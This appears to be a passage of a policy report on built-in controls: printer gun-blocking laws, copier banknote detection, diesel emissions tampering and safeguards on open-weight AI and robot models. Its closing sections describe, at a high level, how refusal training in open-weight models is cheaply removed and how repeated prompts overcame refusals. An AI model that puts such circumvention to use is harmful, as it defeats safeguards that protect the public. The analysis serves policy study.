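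Everytown, which supports the printer laws, found that recoveries of printed guns rose by 1,000% between 2020 and 2024. This is the best available figure for printed guns alone, but a percentage increase does not show whether they are common.

California's figures also combine printed guns with other ghost guns. Police there recovered three ghost guns in 2013 and nearly 11,000 in 2021, when they made up 18.5% of guns linked to suspected crimes. Recoveries had fallen 23% by 2023. A fall in all ghost guns alongside a rise in printed ones is consistent with a shift from kits to printers, but the two sets of figures cover different places and years.

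Supporters of California's bill cited a raid in Santa Rosa in which police seized three printers and 167 guns. But most of the guns were probably not printed, because 150 had obliterated serial numbers and so must have had serial numbers to begin with. In a clearer case in San Jose, investigators found two printers and 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns in a teenager's bedroom.

### The New York and California laws

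New York's governor signed the budget act on 27 May 2026, and California's signed Assembly Bill 2047 (AB 2047) on 26 September.

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Machines covered | 3D printers and computer-controlled machines that carve objects | 3D printers |
| Who must comply | Anyone who sells or delivers one | Makers and anyone who sells one |
| Needed first | A working group must not find blocking infeasible | An ASTM standard must show that blocking is feasible |
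| Possible start | May 2029 if officials use all the time allowed | Mid-2029 to mid-2031 if ASTM publishes in mid-2028 |
| Main exemption | Buyers with both state and federal gun licences | Printers used only for making entertainment props |
| Penalties | Court orders and lawsuits, with a fine for some sellers | None in the act itself |

The New York State Legislature's *N.Y. Executive Law Section 837-AA* contains the state's definitions and timetable. A working group with experts in 3D printing, artificial intelligence, firearms and other fields had to convene within 90 days, by 25 August 2026. It then has a year to recommend standards, and officials have another nine months to turn them into rules. If the group decides that blocking is not technologically feasible, officials do not have to write any rules until it decides that blocking is feasible.

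The sales ban in *Section 396-EEEE* (2026) begins one year after the rules. A buyer with both gun licences can get an unblocked printer, but only after the attorney general verifies the licences, which makes this a know-your-customer check done by officials.

An ordinary printer company that violates New York's act may face only a court order, restitution or a private lawsuit. The act sets a $5,000 fine for each "qualified product" that a "gun industry member" sells unlawfully, but the definitions cover guns, ammunition, gun parts and gun-making files, and do not mention printers.

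California is waiting for ASTM International, which publishes technical standards, to release one for blocking the printing of guns. Under the final text of the bill, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), the state's Department of Justice must check every quarter, starting no later than July 2027, whether ASTM has done so. If the standard shows that blocking is feasible, the department has 24 months to issue its own requirements, and the sales ban begins a year after that. In June 2026, the Public Safety Committee's staff expected ASTM to publish a few months before September 2028. If ASTM has published nothing by 1 July 2029, the department can stop checking, and the ban may never begin.

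Legislators cut the bill back considerably before passing it. CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) shows that earlier versions would have let people sue sellers of unblocked printers and made it a crime to disable the block with intent to make guns. The final act does neither. New York's act also doesn't make it an offence to disable the block, although its working group must recommend ways to reduce the risk of circumvention.

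Neither law affects people who keep the printers they already own. Morales (2026), in *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law*, describes existing machines as exempt, but the rules for reselling them are less clear. An earlier version of California's bill exempted private sales of older printers. The final text does not, although the Department of Justice can add exceptions. New York's ban covers anyone who sells or delivers an unblocked printer, apparently including someone selling a used one to a neighbour.

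### How a printer would recognise a gun part

A printing job starts with a digital model of an object. A program called a slicer divides the model into layers and writes instructions for the printer's movements. The printer's firmware then carries them out. Blocking software would compare the model or the instructions with a library of known gun parts and reject a close match. Under both laws, the printer must not start until the software has cleared the job.

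The June version of California's bill described two designs. In one, the printer's firmware checks the print instructions. In the other, the printer accepts jobs only from an approved slicer that has already checked the model. Checking is easier in the slicer because it has the complete model and runs on a full computer, but the owner can't use other slicing software.

Banknotes carry a pattern that copiers can look for, but gun parts have no such mark, so the software has to judge their shape. Researchers at Syracuse University and the University at Buffalo used a neural network to sort pictures of objects into ten classes, with 98.16% accuracy reported in *Image Dataset for Visual Objects Classification in 3D Printing* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2018). The test was narrow. *C3PO* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2018) describes a related dataset of 62,200 pictures, which showed only 22 models from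 many angles. The harmless models included cups, a horse and a Father's Day trophy, which look much less like gun parts than pipes and brackets do.

Columbia University's *An Adversarial Benchmark for Firearm Detection in 3D Printing* is a harder test because the researchers disguised the files. They used 28 known designs of one illegal part, a device that makes a semi-automatic pistol fire automatically. The final test had roughly 4,000 disguised versions and 1,000 harmless models. The table gives each method's AUC, which measures how well the method separates the two groups. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

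| Method | AUC | Time per file |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical description of the shape | 1.0000 (rounded) | 107 milliseconds |
| Neural network using pictures | 0.9989 | 119 milliseconds |
| Neural network using points on the surface | 0.9938 | 46 milliseconds |
| Matching exact copies of files | 0.50 | 1 millisecond |

The best method missed only two of the disguised parts and raised no false alarms. Columbia concluded that the technology is ready, which is fair for known designs of this one part. But its detectors would not recognise a genuinely new design, and it has not yet tested them on other gun parts. Columbia also assumed that the software had access to the complete model, so the results do not show how well a check inside the printer would work.

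### Why a small error rate matters

Very few print jobs are gun parts, so even an accurate detector can block far more harmless jobs than dangerous ones. Suppose that people run one million print jobs, of which 100 are gun parts. A detector catches 90% of the gun parts and wrongly flags 1% of everything else:

- **Gun parts blocked:** 100 × 0.90 = 90
- **Harmless jobs blocked:** 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

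Fewer than one in 100 blocked jobs would be a gun part. These numbers are assumptions, because nobody has published the real share of print jobs that are gun parts. If that share is lower than one in 10,000, an even higher proportion of blocked jobs would be mistakes.

Columbia's test produced no false alarms on 1,000 harmless models, which looks much better than a 1% false-alarm rate, but with a sample that small the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%. Columbia's target for a product is below 0.01%, and it estimates that proving this would take a dataset 10 to 100 times larger. The table changes only the false-alarm rate.

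| False-alarm rate | Harmless jobs blocked | Share of blocked jobs that are gun parts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.3% | About 3,000 | 2.9% |
| 0.01% | About 100 | 47% |

At Columbia's target rate, blocking would be a minor nuisance for most people. Neither law requires the printer to report a blocked job to the police, so a mistake usually just means that a print doesn't start. But some users would run into more mistakes than others. A hobbyist who prints toys might never see one, while a small company that makes hinges or tool housings might have the same product blocked every day. The opponents listed in the Public Safety Committee's analysis include several aerospace companies.

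The same kind of check would be harder to apply to a robot. A printer receives the whole design before it starts, so the software can compare it with a library of gun designs. A robot carrying a box through a door makes much the same movements whether it is delivering the box or stealing it.

### Objections from printer users

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues that blocking will stop some harmless prints and miss some gun parts. Rory Mir of EFF told Lieb that harmless pipes and wall hangers might resemble gun parts. An open-source hardware advocate quoted by 3D Printing Industry argued that even sophisticated engineering software cannot reliably determine a part's purpose from its shape. Columbia's results weaken this objection for one distinctive part, but not for simple shapes with many uses.

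Another objection is that owners control their printers. Many printers run open-source software, and people can build their own from common components, as they can with robots. In *3D Printer Surveillance*, the security expert Schneier (2026) compares blocking to copy protection, which also tries to stop general-purpose computers from doing particular things. He concludes that blocking "just won't work". Even Bill Decker of the Association of 3D Printing, which supports both laws, expects criminals to get around them and called the policy "more of a political statement than anything else".

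The privacy objections depend on where the checking happens. A coalition of technology and civil rights groups told California legislators that printers are not powerful enough to check designs themselves, so manufacturers would have to inspect every job online. That would expose medical devices, unreleased products and political material to the printer company. But Columbia ran its tests on a laptop, and each check took about a tenth of a second. A slicer on the owner's computer could probably do the same without uploading the design, although its library would still need regular updates. Neither law requires checks to be done this way, and EFF complains that New York's law has no safeguard against the most intrusive methods.

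Opponents also fear that governments or companies will use the same system to block other things. Farrar's examples are protest whistles, repair parts and fan art. Blocking these would take only a small technical change, adding new shapes to the library. US courts have also not settled whether to treat gun-making files as protected speech or more like gun parts. The Supreme Court's 2025 decision on gun kits did not address this.

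### Whether inconvenience is enough

Farrar describes supporters' case as a bet on friction, meaning that most would-be gun makers will give up if the printer refuses. The block could then work without stopping every expert. This is plausible because most people who buy a consumer device never alter its software. Manhattan District Attorney Alvin Bragg told ABC7 New York that the law could be a "complete game changer" (*New law for New York aims to stop 3D printed ghost guns*, 2026). He told CBS News that some young defendants had been watching gaming videos on YouTube and had ended up on a video about making a gun. The law might stop people like them, since a teenager who starts on impulse may well give up at the first obstacle.

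Everytown reports that printing appeals to traffickers because one person can produce dozens of untraceable guns. A trafficker has a financial reason to keep an old printer, buy one in another state or find someone who can remove the block. That printer can then supply many people who would never have managed to print a gun themselves. The laws' effect therefore depends on how many crimes involve guns the offender printed rather than bought from a trafficker, and no published figures separate the two.

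Blocking may work best where the owner wants it. *Daring AM* describes two systems that companies were already developing, one from 3DPrinterOS with Montclair State University and one from Print&Go. Everytown recommends similar restrictions for printers in schools and libraries, where staff control the software and the people printing usually don't own the printer. A school could accept a fairly high error rate because a teacher can look at a blocked design and approve it.

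### Controlling parts that are hard to print

Lawmakers could instead regulate the parts that home printers do not make well. Everytown reports that the most common type of printed gun in the US has a printed frame, and the rest of its parts are factory-made. Buyers can generally get those parts without a background check. Requiring a check would bring printed guns back under the control of gun shops and manufacturers, which are already used to licensing.

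California has taken a small step in this direction by requiring companies to give certain notices and verify the buyer's age before selling or delivering a gun barrel that is not attached to a gun. A full background check would be stricter. It would burden lawful owners who need spare parts, but there are far fewer of them than 3D printer users, and nobody would have to inspect print jobs for toys.

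New York is also applying this approach to conversion devices, the kind of part that Columbia tested. From 31 May 2027, gun dealers will commit a felony if they sell pistols that such a device can readily turn into machine guns, with exceptions for police, the military and some older guns. Dealers are few, licensed and already open to inspection, so this part of the law will be much easier to enforce than the rule for printers. It does nothing about convertible pistols that people already own.

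The 2022 rules on kits are some evidence that controlling parts can work. Ghost-gun recoveries in California fell afterwards, but they had peaked in late 2021 or early 2022, around the time the rules began to change, so something else may have started the decline. The later growth in printing also shows that controlling one part can push people towards another source. Everytown warns that some newer designs need no regulated parts at all, which makes them a particular concern in Europe, where gun laws are stricter. A background check for factory-made parts would not stop someone using those designs, but it would affect the most common printed guns in the US, including those made on printers people already own.

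## Banknote detection in copiers and emissions controls in diesel trucks

The printer laws are too new to show whether owners will leave a built-in control alone, but two other controls have much longer records. Since the early 2000s, many copiers, printers and image-editing programs have blocked attempts to reproduce banknotes, and most of their users never encounter the limit. Diesel pickup trucks have equipment that cleans their exhaust, and US owners have removed it from hundreds of thousands of trucks.

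### How copiers recognise banknotes

Counterfeiting used to take a printer's skills. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, wrote in *Counterfeit Deterrent Features for the Next-Generation Currency Design* (1993) that an unskilled person could now make a faithful colour copy of any document with little risk of discovery. It said many people might therefore try copying money. The council had already called the potential threat to US currency "great" in 1985.

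The central banks of the G10, a group of 11 rich countries, responded by jointly setting up a study group in the early 1990s, according to the trade publication Currency News. In May 2000 their governors authorised work on a system to stop people counterfeiting notes with personal computers. The resulting Counterfeit Deterrence System was introduced in 2004. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, which developed it, now has 36 member central banks and note printers, according to its page *About CBCDG*.

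The system relies on a digital watermark, supplied by the US company Digimarc, that central banks embed in a note's artwork. People hardly notice the watermark, but software can find it in a scanned image. When a copier or program that uses the system finds the watermark, it stops the job and shows the user a message. Many notes also carry a pattern of small rings that colour copiers detect. The computer scientist Markus Kuhn drew attention to this pattern in 2002 and named it the EURion constellation.

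Companies adopted banknote detection voluntarily. Fraud Intelligence's *Making money* describes how the central banks approached hardware and software companies to get them to accept the technology. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group credits "several leading" manufacturers with adopting it. One was Adobe, which acknowledged in January 2004 that it had added banknote detection to its image editor, Photoshop.

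The request was easy to accept because the central banks had already developed the detector, which does not track users and interferes with almost nothing that customers want to do. Someone with a lawful reason to reproduce a note, such as a textbook publisher, can ask the central bank for an image. The arrangement has lasted, and Currency News reports that a renewed agreement for Digimarc's technology runs until the end of 2029.

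### What the counterfeiting figures show

Nobody knows how much counterfeiting the detector prevents, because nobody has counted the people who tried to copy a note, saw the message and gave up.

The National Research Council returned to the subject in *A Path to the Next Generation of U.S. Banknotes* (2007), three years after the system was introduced. The study concluded that the most significant threat came from casual counterfeiters with little or no traditional skill. It said that better digital imaging was giving them professional-class capabilities, and that the internet was helping them share methods and find special materials. Robert Schafrik, who chaired the committee, said the share of counterfeiters using digital tools had risen from less than 1% to more than half in under ten years. The detector did not end digital counterfeiting, though the increase might have been larger without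 it.

The European Central Bank reported that the number of counterfeit euro notes taken out of circulation fell from 899,000 in 2015 to 347,000 in 2021. The detector is a poor explanation for this fall because it had already been in use for more than ten years by 2015. The bank also introduced a new series of notes that were harder to copy between 2013 and 2019, and people used less cash during the pandemic. The detector's effect is also hard to isolate in US figures, because the US redesigned its notes in the 1990s and again from 2003, just before the detector arrived.

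The design of the notes matters because a counterfeiter still has to get someone to accept the copy. The group's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that nobody reimburses a person or business that accepts a fake, so every shop has a reason to check. *Advanced Copier & Printer Technology*, a US government guide, says that anyone who properly checks a typical inkjet copy for security features can detect it fairly easily. A detector that stops only some attempts is still useful, because shops can catch many of the rest.

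### Why truck owners remove emissions controls

*Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020), a report by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), puts a modern diesel pickup's emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx) at about 0.2 grams per mile, roughly a fiftieth of what was standard in the 1980s. The truck sends some of its exhaust back through the engine so that less NOx forms. A filter traps soot, and in newer trucks a catalyst uses a liquid called diesel exhaust fluid to break down NOx. Software in the engine's control unit manages this equipment, checks it for faults and turns on a warning light when something needs repair.

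Emissions equipment in diesel trucks depends on software, so altered software can disable it. Companies sold "delete tunes", which let a truck run without the equipment and without showing a warning. US law prohibits removing the equipment, as well as making, selling or installing parts that mainly serve to defeat it.

According to EPA, owners break this law to save the time and cost of maintenance, get more power, use less fuel or customise the truck. In its data, about half of the removals were on trucks no more than three years old. Many trucks that young are still under warranty, so repair bills are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The owner gets the benefits, while other people breathe most of the extra pollution.

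### How EPA counted the trucks

EPA estimated in November 2020 that owners had removed the emissions controls from 557,478 diesel pickups between 2009 and 2019. DieselNet's *US EPA confirms widespread emission tampering in diesel pickups* (2020) says this was apparently the first attempt in any country to measure the scale of such tampering.

EPA counted sales of delete products, using records from its investigations of the companies involved. Most of these products work on only one vehicle at a time, so it treated each sale as one truck. The total has two parts:

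- **Confirmed sales:** company records showed 352,109.
- **Extrapolated sales:** for some products, EPA had records only from distributors. It judged that these covered 25%, 50% or 75% of all sales and scaled them up accordingly, so 100 recorded sales at 50% coverage became 200. This added 205,369 trucks.

The first part is fairly reliable, but the second depends heavily on EPA's judgement about coverage. The total could be too high if some buyers never installed what they bought. It is more likely to understate all tampering, because EPA had no sales data for 12 of the 57 product lines it knew about. EPA also left out lighter and heavier trucks, as well as pickups whose owners altered the software but kept the equipment. It warned that the figure was not a national estimate.

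EPA estimated the excess pollution by multiplying the number of trucks by their remaining miles and the extra pollution per mile. Trucks in its tests emitted 30 to 300 times as much NOx without their emissions controls. By this estimate, the 557,478 trucks would emit more than 570,000 extra tons of NOx, or about one ton each, and 5,000 extra tons of soot and other fine particles.

The altered trucks were equal to about 15% of the 3.8 million diesel pickups of that size from model year 2003 or later. Their extra NOx equaled the emissions of more than 9 million additional trucks with working controls. This minority would have undone much of the controls' benefit even if every other owner had left them alone.

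### Enforcement against sellers

EPA could find the companies that sold delete products much more easily than the owners who used them. It identified 32 manufacturers of these products and concentrated on makers, sellers, repair shops and commercial fleets. In the few years before November 2020, it resolved more than 70 civil cases covering more than a million illegal devices of all kinds.

Penalties per device were often small. In 2020 the maximum civil penalty was $4,819 per device. KT Performance, a Florida company, had sold and installed about 2,833 products, but EPA fined it only $52,284, or about $18 each, because the company could not afford more. Authorities connected Aaron Rudolf of North Carolina to more than 250,000 devices. He and his company faced $10 million in criminal fines and civil penalties, at most $40 per device, according to Guillén (2026), in *Trump issues Clean Air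 Act pardons for diesel mechanics*. Guillén also describes Matt Geouge, who sold more than 14,000 devices and continued after EPA warned him in 2015. Geouge was sentenced to a year in prison in 2022.

Action against sellers can reduce future sales, but it doesn't restore the trucks that people have already altered. Someone would have to find each truck and make its owner pay to put the equipment back.

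### The change in US policy by 2026

In January 2026 the Justice Department stopped bringing criminal cases over emissions defeat devices, though it said civil cases could continue (Guillén, *DOJ ends criminal prosecutions of vehicle emissions 'defeat devices'*, 2026). Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche argued that the Clean Air Act did not allow criminal charges for this conduct. Federal prosecutors and EPA lawyers had concluded that it did, according to Dealership Guy's *DOJ pulls back on criminal cases tied to emissions defeat devices* (2026).

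Several sellers have since escaped their penalties. In March a court ended the probation of Rudy's Performance Parts, Rudolf's company, and cancelled its unpaid criminal fines, according to the company's lawyers at Sidley (2026). President Trump pardoned Rudolf, Geouge and seven others in July. On 3 December he pardoned nine more people whom the Biden administration had prosecuted under the Clean Air Act, according to ABC News' *Trump grants pardons, commutations to 63 individuals* (2026).

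Removing the controls is still illegal. In June Trump signed a memorandum, *Lowering the Cost of Living by Promoting the Freedom to Fix*, telling EPA to clarify what people may do to their own vehicles. EPA's head, Lee Zeldin, said the agency would not be "going after people who are fixing their own vehicle", according to Aftermarket Intel's *Trump directs EPA to protect right to repair personal vehicles*. *Freedom to Fix* (2026), a review by the law firm Arnold & Porter, found that the memorandum and the guidance that followed added little to existing policy. Owners may repair a vehicle if they return it to its certified condition, and state laws against tampering still apply.

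EPA may also weaken one of the controls. Diesel engines that need exhaust fluid lose power if the driver lets it run out. In July EPA proposed ending this slowdown, which Wolfe (2026), in *EPA finally unveils relaxed NOx rule*, calls troublesome. Environmental groups objected in *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026) that nothing else would effectively make owners keep the tank filled. They calculated that extra NOx would total 2.4 to 4.3 million tons between 2027 and 2055 if only 2% of heavy vehicles ran without the fluid, a share they assumed rather than forecast. Fleets were still waiting for the final rule in mid-November, according to Clark (2026) in *What fleets need to know about EPA's proposed 2027 NOx rule changes*. Those responsible for a control that customers dislike may abandon it, as DJI did with its no-fly zones.

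### Why one control lasted better

| | Banknote detection | Diesel emissions controls |
|---|---|---|
| What the owner gains by removing it | Nothing, for almost everyone | Lower costs or more power |
| How often it affects the owner | Almost never | Whenever the engine runs |
| What it has to recognise | Marks that central banks put on notes | No pattern, because it works continuously |
| Later checks | Shops and banks inspect notes | Some states inspect vehicles |
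| Sellers of removal products | No comparable market is known | At least 32 manufacturers |

The owner's incentive is probably the most important difference. Very few of the millions of people who own copiers want to copy money, so a company could not make much from a product that removed the detector. A delete tune is useful to a truck owner every day. But with only two cases that differ in so many ways, nobody can say exactly how much of the outcome each difference explains.

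Banknote detection is also an unusually easy technical problem. The group's 36 members issue only about 15 currencies, because most use the euro, and each currency has a small number of note designs. Central banks can also put a mark on every new design, which is not an option for gun-part detection.

Later checks were weaker for trucks than for banknotes. A delete tune defeats a truck's emissions controls and can also suppress the fault warnings that an inspector might rely on. A copied banknote, by contrast, has to pass inspection by someone whose equipment the counterfeiter does not control.

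Having well-known sellers to pursue helped EPA, but dozens of companies made delete products because so many truck owners wanted them. If a similar trade grows up around robots, regulators will have businesses to pursue, but by then many owners will probably have removed the controls.

### Robot controls that resemble each case

A speed limit on a robot would resemble the truck case. It would affect the owner every day, and a business could get more work from each machine by removing it. The same is true of a low lifting limit, or a rule that the robot must stop working when its service is overdue. Owners would have a reason to pay for altered software, which would give others a reason to sell it.

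A ban on one rare act would be closer to the copier case. For example, if chemical companies put a standard machine-readable mark on containers of certain dangerous chemicals, makers could program robots to refuse to open them. Few households would encounter the refusal, and a laboratory could buy a robot with permission to handle the containers. But this works only for things that someone can mark in advance. A general ban on hurting people would be much harder to implement because the software would have to understand what was happening around the robot. There may also be no equivalent of the cashier who inspects a banknote, because a robot can do harm before anyone can check.

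If both kinds of control were in the same firmware, an owner who replaced it to make a robot faster could also unintentionally remove the ban on opening dangerous containers. A maker could reduce this risk by keeping the ban in a separate component, or by offering an approved way to raise the speed limit where no bystanders are present.

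## Open-weight models: control after the weights are public

A robot's maker could also build limits into the AI model that controls it. Developers already train chatbots to refuse some requests, and they could train a robot's model to refuse some tasks. Whether an owner can undo that training depends on whether the developer publishes the model's weights (its trained parameters) or keeps them on its own servers.

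### What the host of a model can do

A company that hosts a model can log and filter requests, refuse some of them, close accounts and fix faults in the model. Publishing the weights permanently ends all of this, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute. People can copy the model, pass it on and run it where nobody can monitor them. Open weights also benefit users, who can keep their data private, adapt the model to their work and rely on a version that no company can withdraw.

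The US developer Anthropic runs one of the clearest know-your-customer (KYC) schemes for a hosted model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it released one model in two forms in June 2026. Anyone could use Fable 5, but a weaker model answered questions on some risky topics, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was at first limited to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. The November versions keep this split, and organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

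Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the three levels of access for which security professionals now apply. According to a summary on a Korean developers' forum, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), higher levels have fewer blocks but stricter identity and security checks. Individual researchers can apply for the level for defensive work. Only organisations can get the level for penetration testing, where testers attack a client's systems with permission. All participants must let Anthropic retain data about their use.

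A company that hosts a robot model could do something similar. It might let anyone use the model for housework but let only laboratories it has verified use it to handle dangerous chemicals.

The US government has also shown that it can restrict access to a model within hours by acting through a single host. On Friday 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the order included foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all its customers that night, according to Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Customers the order did not cover therefore lost access too. Two weeks later Anthropic was restoring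 Mythos to selected organisations with the government's permission, according to Moon (2026), in *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*.

### How far open-weight models trail

Nobody could have switched off an open-weight model in this way, so it matters how soon such models can do the same things. Recent estimates of the lag range from about three to ten months. The newest comes from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Epoch AI has measured the lag in general ability, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch's figure for cybersecurity. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) has tested Chinese models, including one covered in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. *How far behind are open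 models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance.

| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| CAISI | General ability of GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |
| Digital Watch | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months |
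| UK AISI | Cybersecurity, mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

Raschka measured the lag between open-weight and closed models by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score on a combined index. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it will grow until someone publishes a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

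Epoch AI repeated a similar comparison for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and averaged the results. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations. This generous standard gave an average lag of four months. Requiring a strictly higher score raised the average to six months.

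Both methods probably make open-weight models look closer to closed models than they are. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more for the public ones. Developers of closed models also don't release some of their best models.

A model can also be close to the leaders overall but far behind in one dangerous skill. Raschka put Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 only 95 days behind at its launch. But in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it never achieved the most serious kind of software attack in 41 attempts, while the leading closed models averaged 20 successes. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading models, though it completed the whole attack once in ten tries.

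### When a capability reaches a home computer

Even when the weights are public, a model may be too big for a robot's onboard computer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed. Stored at 4 bits each, they would take 1.4 terabytes. Nvidia's Jetson Thor robot computer has 128 gigabytes of memory, so 11 of them would be needed just to hold the model.

Most owners would therefore use a smaller model or rent computing power. In August 2025 Epoch AI compared the best models of any size with models that fit on a single top gaming graphics card, which costs less than $2,500. On several common benchmarks, the small models matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI warned that the real lag might be somewhat longer, because small models may be tuned to score well on benchmarks.

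Someone who rents data-centre chips can use the largest open-weight models sooner. The cloud company could then act as a gatekeeper, but it competes with many others. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires some companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement, which gives Moonshot some control over large hosts. Companies that use the model only internally are exempt from this requirement.

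### Removing safety training

Someone with a model's weights can often reverse its refusal training easily, according to UK AISI. In 2023, Gade, Lermen and colleagues reported undoing the safety training of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model for less than $200. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 against prompts meant to bypass its safeguards and found it potentially more robust than other Chinese open-weight models. But CAISI added that people who run such a model themselves can get around its safeguards however well it withstands such prompts.

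Some open-weight models refuse very little to begin with. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused UK AISI's cybersecurity tasks, but a few repeat attempts overcame these refusals. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the joint tests.

Robot models pose a further problem because adapting them is part of normal use, and a developer cannot easily allow this while preventing training that removes the model's refusals. A laboratory that buys a new arm has to train the model on examples of that arm at work. The company Physical Intelligence reported that 1 to 20 hours of examples were enough to adapt its open-weight model π0 to a variety of tasks.

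### Filtering what a model learns

Researchers have looked for safeguards that survive such changes. The most promising approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this on language models with 6.9 billion parameters by filtering out material related to biological weapons. The filtering had several stages and took less than 1% of the computing used in training. The researchers then trained matching models on the filtered and unfiltered data.

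The filtered models did much worse on questions about the dangerous material and about as well on everything else. They were also substantially resistant to attempts to teach them the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. Safeguards added after training failed with less than a tenth as much text.

These results are good compared with refusal training, but 300 million tokens is little training. At six operations per parameter per token, one H100 chip could do it in about nine hours, at a rental cost of less than $30. The tests therefore do not show that filtering would stop a well-funded group. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites later work in which undoing a filter took orders of magnitude more computing than undoing other safeguards. One of those studies, by Rathi and Radford, found that filtering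 reduced the unwanted ability more in larger models, but its largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters.

Filtering has two other limits. *Deep Ignorance* found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so a model connected to a search tool might look it up. The paper also found that a second safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful content, helped prevent this. Filtering also makes the knowledge unavailable from the model to all users, including scientists whom a KYC scheme would approve.

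Developers of biological models already leave risky data out of training. The training data for Evo 2, a model of DNA, excludes viruses that infect complex organisms such as humans. Other researchers have since improved some of the model's risky abilities by training it on those viruses.

Filtering training data would be less effective for robots because most of what a robot learns is harmless in itself. A developer could remove demonstrations of handling weapons, but not of gripping, carrying or opening doors, because customers are paying for those skills. An owner could then teach the robot the missing task by demonstrating it. Filtering works better where harm depends on rare knowledge, such as how to make a poison. A robot's planning model might need such knowledge to cause that harm, just as a chatbot would.

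### Which robot models people can download

Several leading robot foundation models are already public. The table shows how developers first made six of them available in 2025. Some developers have since released newer versions.

| Model | Developer | Who could use it | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1 | Nvidia | Anyone | On the robot or a nearby computer |
| π0.5 | Physical Intelligence | Anyone | On a computer with a good graphics card |
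| SmolVLA | Hugging Face | Anyone | On an ordinary home computer |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | Google DeepMind | Developers with an account | On Google's servers |
| Gemini Robotics On-Device | Google DeepMind | Selected testers | On the robot |
| Helix | Figure AI | Figure AI only | On Figure AI's robots |

The public models are small compared with chatbot models. π0.5 needs a little over 8 gigabytes of graphics memory, which many gaming computers have. The humanoid makers AgiBot and Unitree have also published their own robot models.

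A model can run on a robot without being public. Figure AI's Helix runs entirely on the robot's own computers, but the company has not published the weights. Storing the weights on the robot protects them less than keeping them on a server, because every customer who owns a robot has a copy. If one person managed to extract that copy, others could use it too.

None of the lag estimates above measures how well a model controls a robot. The closest evidence is a test of visual and spatial reasoning listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Models answered questions about 60 photographs of people's progress in assembling IKEA furniture. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, with open-weight models about seven months behind. This skill is useful for a robot, but the test did not require models to handle physical objects.

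Comparisons on real robots are rare and mostly come from developers testing their own models. In 2024, about eight months after Google DeepMind introduced its closed model RT-2-X, OpenVLA's developers compared it with their open-weight model. OpenVLA had 7 billion parameters to RT-2-X's 55 billion, but its success rate was 16.5 percentage points higher across 29 tasks. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that Gemini Robotics did better than the company's own retrained version of π0. Results depend heavily on the robot and the room, so these tests cannot reliably show how many months open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

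A developer can publish a robot model's weights within months of announcing the model. Physical Intelligence announced π0 in October 2024 and published the weights about three months later. For π0.5, which it had tested in homes that were not in the training data, the delay was about five months.

### If the robot's planning runs in a data centre

A moving robot cannot wait long for a distant server, so developers divide the work between the server and the robot. In the original Gemini Robotics, a large model on a server interpreted the camera images and the instruction, usually returning a result in less than 160 milliseconds. A smaller program on the robot turned each result into a series of movements. The whole cycle took about a quarter of a second, but the robot could still make 50 small adjustments per second because each result covered several of them.

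This design gives the host a chokepoint, because closing the account would leave the robot without the software that works out how to do a task. The host also receives the instructions and images, so it can refuse a particular job, though it may not always recognise a harmful one.

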